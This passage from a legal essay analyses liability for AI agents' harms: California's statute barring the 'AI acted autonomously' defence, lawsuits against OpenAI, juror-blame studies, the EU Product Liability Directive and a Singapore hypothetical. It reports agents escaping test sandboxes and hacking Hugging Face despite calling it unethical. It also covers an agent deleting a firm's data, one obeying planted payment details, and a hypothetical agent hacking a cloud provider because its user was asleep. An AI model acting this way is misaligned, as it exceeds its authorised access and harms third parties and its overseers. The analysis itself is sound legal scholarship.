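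Bathaee's argument is strongest where liability depends on a state of mind. In a market manipulation case, for example, the claimant may have to prove that a trader meant to move the price. If the trader's program chose the trades for reasons nobody understands, there may be no such intention to find. Negligence, however, requires neither intent nor foresight of the particular error.

Bathaee and MacKenzie also disagree less than it first appears, because the constraints and monitoring that Bathaee would use to judge autonomous systems are matters of human conduct. An agent built on a language model leaves more to examine than many of the systems Bathaee had in mind, since its instructions and tool calls are readable. But MacKenzie's reply does not solve the bakery's problem. Even if everybody understood why the model chose the wrong account, the chance that a gate would have stopped the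 payment might still be 30%, and the bakery would lose because the precaution was weak.

### A breach without damages

A county health inspector found safety equipment missing at one of the Lone Palm's pools in December 1959 and again in April 1960, so the motel was known to be breaking the rules more than a year before the Hafts drowned. In *Saelzler* the majority assumed that the owners had been careless and still rejected the claim. A breach is therefore still a breach even when causation is uncertain, although the uncertainty can prevent the victim from recovering damages.

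Some legal claims do not require proof of loss. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, can act before anyone is harmed if an unfair business practice is likely to cause substantial injury. English contract law lets a customer sue over a broken promise to provide an approval gate even if the breach caused no loss, though the award may be only a token sum. A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, which might require a firm to add a gate before its agent makes more payments. The claimant would need to show a real risk of future harm, and a bakery that has already switched to other software may not face that risk.

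## The California lawsuits against OpenAI and the law against blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm on its own. One of two California lawsuits over the Hugging Face intrusion relies on this section. But the section rules out only that defense, and the hardest issue in the lawsuit is what people at OpenAI knew.

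### What the statute forbids

The California Legislature's *AB 316*, the bill that created the section, bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused" the claimant's harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, explains that the rule applies in any civil lawsuit. If the flour supplier sued the bakery over an unpaid invoice, the bakery therefore could not argue that the agent had picked the wrong account by itself.

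Defendants had rarely tried this argument before. The California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) that it knew of no case in which the argument had succeeded. Its example of a failed attempt came from Canada. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt 812 Canadian dollars.

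The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They feared that courts would read it as excluding all evidence about an AI system's behaviour, even evidence relevant to causation. In September 2025 the California Legislature amended the bill to clarify that a defendant may still present "evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability" and evidence that another "person or entity" was at fault. The claimant must still prove every element of the claim. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

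The amendment may have restored an argument that some legislators thought they were ruling out. In May 2025 the Assembly committee quoted an earlier analysis saying the bill would stop defendants from arguing that an AI had "acted unforeseeably". Under the final text, a developer cannot argue that the agent caused the harm on its own, but it can argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen what the agent did. The developer might use the same trace of surprising behaviour to support either argument, and a judge would have to decide which one it was really making. The permitted argument will often fail, because the claimant only has to show that the general kind of harm was foreseeable.

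### The bakery with and without the statute

Suppose the bakery sues the accounting-software firm in California, and the court allows a negligence claim for a purely financial loss. The bakery proves that a careful firm would have installed an approval gate. It also proves that its bookkeeper, who had phoned suppliers about every earlier change of bank details, would have refused the payment. The firm's only defense is that nobody told the agent to change the account number, so the agent, not the firm, caused the loss.

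Without the statute, a jury might accept that answer and award the bakery nothing. Under the statute, the judge keeps the argument from the jury and the bakery recovers its $8,000. The statute may rarely change the outcome in this way, since the Assembly committee thought the defence would probably have failed anyway.

Suppose instead that the bookkeeper had no such habit, and good studies indicate that reviewers stop only 30% of such payments. The firm argues that an approval gate would probably have made no difference, and doesn't mention the agent's autonomy. Section 1714.46 allows this argument because it is evidence about causation, and the bakery loses with or without the statute.

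### Two lawsuits over the intrusion

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit legal group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Hugging Face is not a party. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, called the company "the obvious potential plaintiff" but said it was not taking action.

LASST therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a person or group injured by a business's unlawful or unfair practices ask a court to stop those practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST's claimed injury is the "dozens of hours" its staff diverted to briefing regulators and the public about the attack. OpenAI could reply that LASST chose to do that work. If the court agreed, the case could end before anyone examined what the agents did.

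LASST alleges that OpenAI engaged in an unlawful practice by violating section 502 of the Penal Code, California's computer-crime statute, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes access to it. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took data and introduced a "computer contaminant". Separately, it argues that OpenAI acts unfairly by leaving others to bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions, according to Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026).

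To connect the agents' acts to OpenAI, LASST argues that the company developed and deployed the agents, and it cites section 1714.46 to block the defense that they acted alone. LASST also points to human decisions, including OpenAI's decision to run the tests without the classifiers (filtering programs) meant to stop high-risk hacking, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

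The State of California sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as public safety. It also alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control.

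The state puts less weight than LASST on what the agents did and more on OpenAI's own choices. In its complaint, the state dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness and poor oversight. This is close to a negligence argument, although the state is not suing for negligence.

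According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious each incident was, and the state accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide the details. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the complaint describes other incidents at RubyGems, a library of shared code, and at the Wikimedia Foundation.

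| | LASST's lawsuit | The state's lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Unlawful and unfair business practices | Public nuisance and unfair competition, including misleading the public |
| Mental state | Knowledge for the computer-crime violation; no intent needed for unfairness | No intent to attack anyone needed, but the state alleges that OpenAI knew of the danger |
| Link to OpenAI | It gained access through agents that it built and ran | It tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards |
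| Remedy | Orders against unauthorised access and unfair practices; lawyers' fees | Orders to end the danger and change its practices; surrender of profits; $2,500 per violation |

OpenAI called LASST's lawsuit "completely without merit". It told the Associated Press that California "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also said that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

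Other labs' practices are some evidence of what reasonable care requires, but a whole industry can be careless. Four non-profit groups make roughly that accusation in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX companies as well as OpenAI.

Coverage up to 17 November includes no ruling in the LASST lawsuit or the state lawsuit, both filed shortly before. Neither claimant is seeking compensation, so neither has to prove how much of Hugging Face's loss OpenAI's carelessness caused.

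### Causing an intrusion and knowing about it

But-for causation is probably the easier part of LASST's computer-crime claim to prove, because the attack came from tests that OpenAI had chosen to resume. California's statute also requires knowledge, and a company can cause a break-in without knowing about it. The main federal computer-crime statute likewise applies only to intentional or knowing access.

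LASST must still prove that OpenAI knew of the access, because section 1714.46 only removes the defence that the agents acted autonomously. OpenAI can deny that it knew without raising that defence.

LASST alleges that the agents themselves "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face. Some agents wrote that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical", and one called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking", which supports the allegation. Courts often treat an employee's knowledge as the employer's, but an AI agent is not a person, and no settled rule treats what a model writes as its developer's knowledge.

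The Ninth Circuit's reasoning in *Amazon v. Perplexity* could help both sides. If an AI assistant is "a tool, not a person", then whoever uses the tool is accessing the computer, and here that appears to be OpenAI. But a tool has no knowledge, so LASST would have to prove what OpenAI's staff knew. California's courts do not have to follow a federal court's reading of California law.

LASST therefore also alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Its complaint cites the warnings before the attack, from the agents' internet access in May to their takeover of the shared package store, which it dates to 26 June.

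These events are good evidence that some staff knew agents could escape the test environment, but weaker evidence that staff knew the agents would break into another company. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises the allegation as being that OpenAI knew its agents were "running amok", but OpenAI could have known that without knowing they were inside Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI says its staff linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face only after the attack had ended.

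The claim may therefore depend largely on what a defendant has to know. The warnings give LASST a serious case if OpenAI only had to know that its agents were using other people's computers without permission, but the claim looks weak on the public evidence if OpenAI had to know about the access to Hugging Face. Proof that staff knew at the time about the other OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face in May would strengthen the claim considerably. Incidents that OpenAI discovered in August are not evidence of what it knew in July, even if they happened in May.

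Wilful blindness is also hard to prove. American courts usually require proof that the defendant believed a fact was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. OpenAI's staff investigated the scanning alert of 27 June before letting the test continue, which looks more like bad judgement than an effort to avoid the truth. An email from a manager telling staff not to look further would be much stronger evidence of wilful blindness.

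Different employees at the company also knew different things about the agents' message board, and American courts disagree about whether to combine their knowledge when deciding what the company knew.

The same warnings are more useful to the state, which can argue that they made the danger foreseeable and OpenAI's assurances misleading. They would also be strong evidence if Hugging Face sued for negligence. Hugging Face would need to show only that a reasonable developer would have recognised the danger, so scattered knowledge might itself be evidence of carelessness.

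The knowledge requirement could also weaken the order LASST wants, which would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing" computers without authorisation, including through its agents. If OpenAI did not know about the July attack, that order would not have prohibited it. LASST also requests a wider order against unfair practices, which might cover careless testing. After another escape, OpenAI would also find it harder to claim it did not know, now that it has investigated this one.

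### Whom people blame when an AI agent acted

A judge would normally decide both California lawsuits without a jury because of the kinds of claims involved. A business that sued for damages could usually have a jury, and the jurors might blame the AI regardless of the law.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies with nearly 700 British and American participants. Each participant read a short story in which hacked bank accounts led to financial losses, then rated how much each party had caused the harm, from 0 to 100. The ratings did not have to add up to 100.

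In the basic story, a user asks an AI to make money and the AI chooses to hack the accounts. Participants scored the AI 80 on average and the user 42. In a second study, when the user had ordered the hacking, the user scored 82 and the AI 62. People seem to give the higher score to whoever chose the harmful method, even if somebody else carried it out. When the AI chose the goal as well as the method, its score hardly changed.

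Participants also estimated how likely the harm would have been without each party. In the basic story, their estimates were 16 out of 100 without the AI and 38 without the user, although the AI had acted on the user's request. They seem to have thought that the AI might have caused the harm without being asked, or to have confused causation with blame. A juror who reasoned the same way might underestimate the effect of a deployer's decision to give an agent its task.

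Another study swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a person chose to hack the banks. Participants rated the person above 90 as a cause and the AI below 30. People therefore judged a human hacker to be more of a cause than an AI that made the same choice.

In the study most relevant to OpenAI, the scenario included a developer that had skipped its security tests. Participants rated the developer about as much a cause of the harm as the AI, even though the developer was further removed from it. Adding the developer barely changed the AI's ratings but lowered the user's. In the last study, dividing the AI into a language model and a tool that carried out its plans lowered the user's score from 51 to 25. A company that gave an agent its task might therefore look less responsible if its lawyers described the agent as several components.

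These studies used variations on one story and told participants exactly what each party had done, whereas a jury would hear disputed evidence and discuss it. The ratings also don't show how people would divide responsibility if the shares had to total 100%, as they do when a jury allocates fault.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, studied that division with 199 American participants acting as jurors, who each judged two of four stories. In one story, which resembled the PocketOS incident, an AI system deleted a business's data after the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups.

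Participants in the experiment first divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. They then learned that an AI is not a legal person and divided the fault again without it. Finally, they learned some rules for turning fault into compensation and divided the fault a third time, while a calculator showed what each party would pay or receive.

In the first phase, 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. That produced 97 answers in which the AI's share had to be reassigned. Nguyen and colleagues compared the second answers with two benchmarks. One moves the AI's whole share to the deployer, as if the AI were its employee. The other divides the AI's share among the remaining parties in proportion to their existing shares. The table applies both benchmarks to an answer that three participants gave and shows how one of those participants then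 revised it.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| AI's share moved to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| AI's share divided in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| One participant's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

This participant blamed the deployer less once the AI was no longer on the list. Where a victim's fault reduces compensation in proportion, a victim with a $100,000 loss would receive $15,000 less if their share of the fault rose from 10% to 25%.

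By the first benchmark, some of the AI's blame moved to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 answers (73%). It went to the user alone in 31, the victim alone in 23 and both in 17. By the second benchmark, which is less demanding of the deployer, blame moved to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 answers (27%). The 27% is better evidence of a shift against victims and users, because the 73% includes people who scaled up everyone's share.

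The third phase tested whether jurors would change their findings to help a victim get paid. Under some rules, a small change in the victim's share of fault can greatly change the compensation. For example, a rule may deny all compensation to a victim who is at least 50% at fault. Participants who learned such a rule crossed its threshold in only 10 of 258 answers. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, which restored the compensation, but gave the same reasons as before.

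Even the 27% is uncertain. No comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, so some participants may have changed their answers simply on second thought. Participants decided alone, from short descriptions, without hearing lawyers or witnesses. Two of the four stories deliberately gave the deployer no causal role, so moving blame to someone else could be correct. But about three-quarters of the answers that blamed the AI came from the other two stories.

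The experiment suggests a possible weakness in section 1714.46. The section stops the software firm from blaming its agent but does not require jurors to assign the agent's share of the blame to the firm. The firm may still argue that another person was at fault, and jurors who can no longer blame the AI may find that argument more attractive.

Nguyen and colleagues propose making every careless deployer or user of an AI system liable for the victim's whole compensation. A victim could then collect everything from the deployer even if jurors had shifted some of the deployer's blame to a user who could not pay. The proposal would not help when jurors shift blame to the victim. It would also do little for the bakery, because the bookkeeper who used the agent works there, and blame shifted to the bookkeeper would probably reduce the bakery's own compensation.

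## The European Union's Product Liability Directive: disclosure and presumed causation

California's statute removes one defence but still requires the claimant to prove causation in the usual way. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, goes further for consumers. It lets a person harmed by defective software ask a court to make the manufacturer disclose its records. In some circumstances the court must then presume that the software was defective, or that the defect caused the harm. The claimant does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

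The 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws that put the directive into effect. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), Germany published its law on 27 October, but Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Sweden's proposed start date is 1 January 2027, three weeks after the deadline, according to a notice from its parliament, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026).

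If a member state has not put the directive into national law by the deadline, a consumer generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. The national court must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows, and the consumer may have a claim against the state for the delay.

### Products, defendants and damage

The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected this date in May from 9 December, which would have left products launched that day under neither the old law nor the new one. An agent launched earlier stays under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software. A later update might bring it under the new rules if it amounts to a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the manufacturer did not foresee in its original risk assessment and that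 alters the danger. Replacing an agent's model could qualify, but courts will have to decide how large a change is enough.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, make clear that this includes AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. That settles for Europe whether an agent is a product or a service. Free software also counts if a business supplies it commercially, but open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity does not.

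A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The company that develops an agent, or sells it under its own name, is liable as the manufacturer. If a defective component, such as the language model, made the agent defective, the component's manufacturer is also liable, and the victim can recover full compensation from either company. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A distributor is liable only if the victim cannot identify any of these companies and the distributor fails to name one of them or its own supplier within a month.

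A fraudster's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, so a company whose agent obeyed an instruction planted on a web page could not deduct the fraudster's share of the damages. Nor can a manufacturer reduce its liability by contract, though the victim's own fault can reduce it.

Only natural persons can suffer compensable damage under the directive, and only damage of three kinds:

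- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

The list leaves out purely financial loss, so the directive will probably not help a consumer whose agent pays the wrong person or books the wrong flight. The directive is most likely to apply to an ordinary AI agent when the agent deletes files.

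### Article 9: getting the records

Under Article 9(1), a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can obtain an order for the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". Plausibility has to be a lower standard than proof, or the order would come too late to be useful. Article 9(2) gives the defendant a matching right. A software company could, for example, ask for the claimant's device logs to check whether somebody else deleted the files.

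The third and fourth paragraphs limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, taking account of trade secrets and the interests of third parties. A claimant might therefore get the trace of one run but not the model's training data. If the evidence contains a trade secret, the fifth paragraph lets the court protect the secret during and after the case, perhaps by restricting who may read the evidence.

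The sixth paragraph, which may matter most for AI agents, lets a court require a party to present its evidence in an accessible and understandable form if the cost is proportionate. A company that hands over millions of tokens of raw output could also have to produce a readable timeline. The last paragraph leaves existing national rules on pre-trial disclosure unchanged.

Member states are applying these rules differently. Covington (2025), a law firm's overview updated in August 2026, reports that Denmark's draft lets courts order parties to compile new documents from existing information. Finland's draft lets courts order only how existing evidence is presented, and doesn't let them enforce those orders with fines or bailiffs. A Finnish claimant would have to rely on the penalty in Article 10, a presumption against the defendant.

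### Article 10: what a court must presume

Article 10 begins with the ordinary rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The next three paragraphs list situations in which a court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, but the claimant must still prove the damage.

| Paragraph | What the claimant must establish | What the court presumes |
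|---|---|---|
| 10(2)(a) | The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | Defect |
| 10(2)(b) | The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the risk of this damage | Defect |
| 10(2)(c) | An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
| 10(3) | The product has a defect that typically leads to this kind of damage | Causal link |
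| 10(4) | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the point in dispute is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

A company that hides its records faces a presumption that its product was defective, but the claimant must still establish causation separately. Claimants will often be able to do this under Article 10(3).

The directive does not define "excessive difficulties". Under the recitals, courts should decide case by case, considering the complexity of the product, the technology, the data and the causal link. The recitals' examples include machine learning as a complex technology, and a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant must argue that the difficulty exists but does not have to prove it or explain which features of the system create it, since that would require the technical expertise the claimant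 lacks.

Technical complexity alone is not enough to trigger the presumption of causation. The bakery's dispute showed that a court can often follow an agent's actions without understanding its model, and a defendant that hands over a clear trace could argue that proof is no longer excessively difficult. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording, which might conflict with the directive because it generally forbids states from being more generous to claimants than it is.

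The claimant must also show that the defect or causal link is "likely", another word the directive leaves undefined. The recitals contrast it with national standards that often require a high degree of probability. If "likely" means more than 50%, Article 10(4) could change many cases in countries with such a standard, but very few in Ireland, where claimants already only have to show that a fact is more likely than not.

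Article 10(5) allows the defendant to rebut any of these presumptions. To prevent the Article 10(4) presumption from arising, the defendant can dispute that proof is excessively difficult or that the claimant's theory is likely. If the presumption still arises, the defendant can offer evidence that the product was safe or that something else caused the damage.

Article 11 also provides separate defences, one of which lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. A developer might invoke this defence when an agent behaves unexpectedly. Because the test covers everyone's knowledge, not only the developer's, it would be hard to maintain after PocketOS that nobody knew agents could delete the wrong data. Finland's draft omits this defence, while Germany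 keeps it.

### A family's deleted records

Suppose that in February 2027 a woman in Germany subscribes to a newly launched AI assistant and asks it to remove duplicate files from her online storage. The next morning, a folder that held twenty years of family photographs and letters is empty. She pays a recovery firm €1,800 and gets half of them back. The assistant's provider suggests that she or another app deleted the files. The provider's only record of the run is a line that reads "clean-up complete".

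Her instruction, that line and the storage company's log, which records 9,000 deletions in four minutes at two in the morning, should make her claim plausible. The court orders the provider to disclose its records, but the provider has only the one line to hand over.

Article 10(2)(a) may not help the claimant here. The provider has disclosed everything at its disposal, so a court could find no failure to disclose. On that reading, a company that never kept a trace is better off than one that kept a trace and refuses to disclose it. The directive contains no general duty to keep logs, and no rule like the one in *Haft*, where the court shifted the burden of proof because the motel's carelessness had left no witness.

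The provision on obvious malfunctions suits the claimant better. An assistant that deletes the only copy of a file when asked to remove duplicates has obviously malfunctioned, and tidying files is its ordinary use. She must still show that the malfunction caused her loss. If the storage log attributes the deletions to the access key she gave the assistant, she has shown this, and the court must presume a defect. Because lost files are a typical result of such a defect, the court must also presume under Article 10(3) that the defect caused the loss.

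Now suppose the log attributes every deletion to her account, and a photo-syncing app was also running that night. She cannot tell which program emptied the folder, and a disclosure order would not help because nobody kept a trace. She would argue under Article 10(4) that the missing trace and the assistant's complexity make proof excessively difficult. She would still need evidence that the assistant was the likely cause. Her expert could give the assistant the same task on copies of similar folders and find that it sometimes deletes originals, while the syncing app never does.

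The provider could rebut the presumption by proving that the syncing app had a known fault that week, or that she had told the assistant to clear the whole folder. The provider's own trace would have been the best evidence of either. Without it, the provider would find it harder to rebut the presumption, even though it avoided the separate presumption of defectiveness in Article 10(2)(a).

She should choose the alleged defect carefully. If she alleges that the assistant lacked a confirmation step, the provider can reply that she would have clicked "yes" anyway, as the software firm could in the bakery's case. If she alleges instead that the assistant cannot distinguish a duplicate from an original, her probable answer to a prompt matters much less.

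She can recover the €1,800. Compensation for the sentimental value of the lost photographs depends on national law. The provider may argue that she should have kept a backup. If the storage company had restored everything free of charge, the recitals suggest that she would have suffered no material loss from the deletion.

### Paying for harm that somebody else caused

Manufacturers object that presumptions will make them pay for harms their products did not cause. In *Product liability extended*, DIHK, the association of German chambers of industry and commerce, expects people to become more willing to sue. A company may settle a doubtful claim because disproving it costs more than settling.

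The objection is correct but incomplete. Imagine 100 families with deleted files and evidence that gives each a 70% chance that the assistant deleted them. If a court presumes causation in every case and the provider cannot rebut it, the provider pays all 100 families, including 30 whose files the assistant did not delete. But if the court required 90% certainty, it would reject all 100 claims, and 70 families would bear losses that the assistant caused. The presumption produces fewer wrong results, and when the cause is uncertain, it places the loss on the provider, which could have recorded the run.

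That reply depends on what courts mean by "likely". If they accept a 40% chance, then in 100 such cases the provider pays for 60 harms it did not cause to compensate 40 families, and the objection becomes much stronger. The reply is also weaker for a small company that rents its model. The company can log its own agent's actions, but the developer holds the evidence about the model, and Article 9 gives a defendant disclosure only from the claimant. After paying the family, the company could try to recover the money from the developer. It would need to prove that the model was defective, probably without the help of Article 10, which eases proof for injured people.

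### When the lost data belongs to a business

If the same assistant wipes the project files of a small architecture company, the company gets no compensation under the directive. It is not a natural person, and its data serves professional purposes. An architect who works alone is a natural person but still gets no compensation, because the files serve professional purposes.

The directive treats property and data differently when they are used for both work and personal purposes. A laptop that the architect uses for both work and family photographs is covered, because the directive excludes only property used *exclusively* for professional purposes. According to the recitals, however, a data file used even partly for work is not covered. If the agent destroyed the laptop, the architect could claim for the machine but not for a client list stored on it.

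Claims under the directive by PocketOS, the car-rental firms that depended on it, Hugging Face and the bakery would all fail for similar reasons. They would keep their rights under contract and negligence law, but the directive's disclosure rules and presumptions would not apply to those claims. Businesses are often better able than families to keep backups and negotiate contracts, which partly justifies treating them differently. That justification is weaker for a two-person company that accepted the same standard terms as any consumer.

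### The AI Act's duties to log and oversee

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, could supply some of the records that the directive relies on. The Act's duties on logging and human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems.

Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The article does not specify which fields the logs must contain for most systems, so a compliant log might lack the exact inputs and model settings that an expert needs for a replay. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 puts a similar duty on deployers.

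Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In Tempe, Uber relied on one poorly supervised driver, which is the kind of failure these articles address.

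Few of the agents in these cases would count as high-risk, a category that depends mainly on what a system is used for. It includes systems that screen job applicants, assess consumers' credit or prioritise emergency calls, and AI safety components in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent that pays a bakery's invoices, writes code or organises family photographs would ordinarily not be high-risk.

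The duties also do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The directive's presumptions will therefore apply for about a year before these duties do.

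After that, a breach of the AI Act could trigger the presumption of defect in Article 10(2)(b). Suppose that in 2028 an agent that ranks emergency calls puts a call about a heart attack last in the queue, and the patient suffers lasting injury. If the provider gave the operators no way to override the ranking, the system broke a safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, and the patient has a strong case for the presumption.

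The presumption of defectiveness fits a missing log less naturally, because recording a mistake does not prevent it. Under the recitals, however, courts should presume that a product is defective if it lacks legally required logging. The patient would then have to link the defect to the injury. Article 10(3) may not help, since a late ambulance is not a typical result of a missing log. Article 10(4) might help if the patient can show that the agent's ranking probably caused the delay.

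A product defect is harder to prove when the breach lies in how people acted. If a system logs properly but its provider deletes the logs after a month, the provider has broken Article 19, but the product had the required feature. If an ambulance service assigns untrained staff to watch the agent, this is evidence of the service's negligence and does not make the product defective.

The six-month minimum may also be too short. Under the directive, a claimant has three years to sue from when they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. A provider could lawfully delete the trace long before the claimant sues.

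### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published a proposal for an AI Liability Directive together with its draft of the new product rules. The AI Liability Directive would have applied to people who sue over carelessness. It would have left fault to national law and made causation easier to prove.

Its main presumption linked the defendant's fault to what the AI system did. A claimant had to show three things:

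1. The defendant had breached a duty of care directly intended to protect against the damage.
2. It was reasonably likely that this fault had influenced the system's output, or its failure to produce one.
3. The output, or the failure, had caused the damage.

The court could then presume that the fault had caused the output, and the defendant could rebut that presumption. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove. The proposal would also have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, sometimes before a lawsuit began.

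In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement, and it withdrew it later that year. Some governments and companies had doubted that Europe needed another liability law after the AI Act and the new product rules. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, opposed the withdrawal.

The product rules do not fill the gap, because they exclude business data and purely financial losses and do not cover a company that only uses a defective agent it bought, since that company is not a manufacturer. A European bakery that sues for negligence must therefore prove under national law that the defendant's carelessness caused the wrong payment. That country's courts determine what disclosure the bakery can get and whether to make causation easier to prove.

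The withdrawn presumption might have helped the bakery if the software firm had carelessly instructed its agent to trust bank details on websites. The bakery could have shown that the instruction was reasonably likely to have influenced the agent's choice of account, and the firm would then have had to disprove the link. The presumption would have helped less with the missing approval gate, because a gate acts after the model has requested the payment, so its absence did not influence that request. Unless a court treated the completed payment as the system's output, the bakery would still have had to prove that its bookkeeper would have refused the payment.

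## A Singapore hypothetical: negligence compared with strict liability

The European directive spares some consumers from proving that a software company was careless, but it does not cover claims by businesses or claims for purely financial losses. Lawyers in Singapore have considered whether a wider form of strict liability should apply to AI agents. Between March and May 2026, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a public body, brought together more than 20 of them from government, universities, law firms and companies. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) records their discussions, in which they applied negligence and strict liability to a hypothetical case.

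### A booking at midnight

Company Y sells an AI personal assistant that operates a computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Its terms of use forbid illegal activity, warn that the agent may do unexpected things, and make users responsible for whatever it does. Alice, a customer, gives the agent access to a document, stored with the cloud company Z, that contains her phone number and credit card details. Each time she gives the agent a new task, she tells it to ask her before taking any sensitive or high-impact action that she has not already authorised.

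One day she asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. At midnight Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent cannot open the document. It hacks into Z's servers to get the data, even though Z has industry-standard security. The break-in prolongs the outage, which costs Z money. It also exposes other people's documents, and some of those people later lose money to identity thieves.

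In its written reasoning, the agent described the break-in as a high-impact action that it would normally consult Alice about. But she was asleep, and the class might soon be full.

### Negligence claims against each party

Z and the people whose data leaked would first have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care. The group generally agreed that harm to them was foreseeable, but Singapore's courts also require a close enough relationship between the parties. Y had no dealings with the people whose documents leaked, so a duty to them might amount to a duty to the whole world. The claimants could reply that companies release agents for large-scale use and are expected to keep fixing the agents' security flaws, so the companies should have strangers in mind. If that reply failed, the case would end before the court examined what Y did.

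If there is a duty, breach depends on what each party controlled. The model's developer could have trained the model to follow instructions more reliably and to refuse illegal acts, and told Y about the remaining weaknesses. It would be hard to prove that the training fell short, because there is no accepted rule for how much training data is enough. The tooling provider, whose software turned the model's choices into clicks, has a better defence because its tool worked as intended. It would probably be liable only if it should have blocked the route the agent took, for example because the agent used a website known to be harmful.

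Y is a more promising defendant because it designed the agent and could have tested how the agent behaved when it met an obstacle. The disclaimer in Y's terms does not bind Z or the other victims, who never agreed to it, but the group thought the disclaimer might narrow Y's duty.

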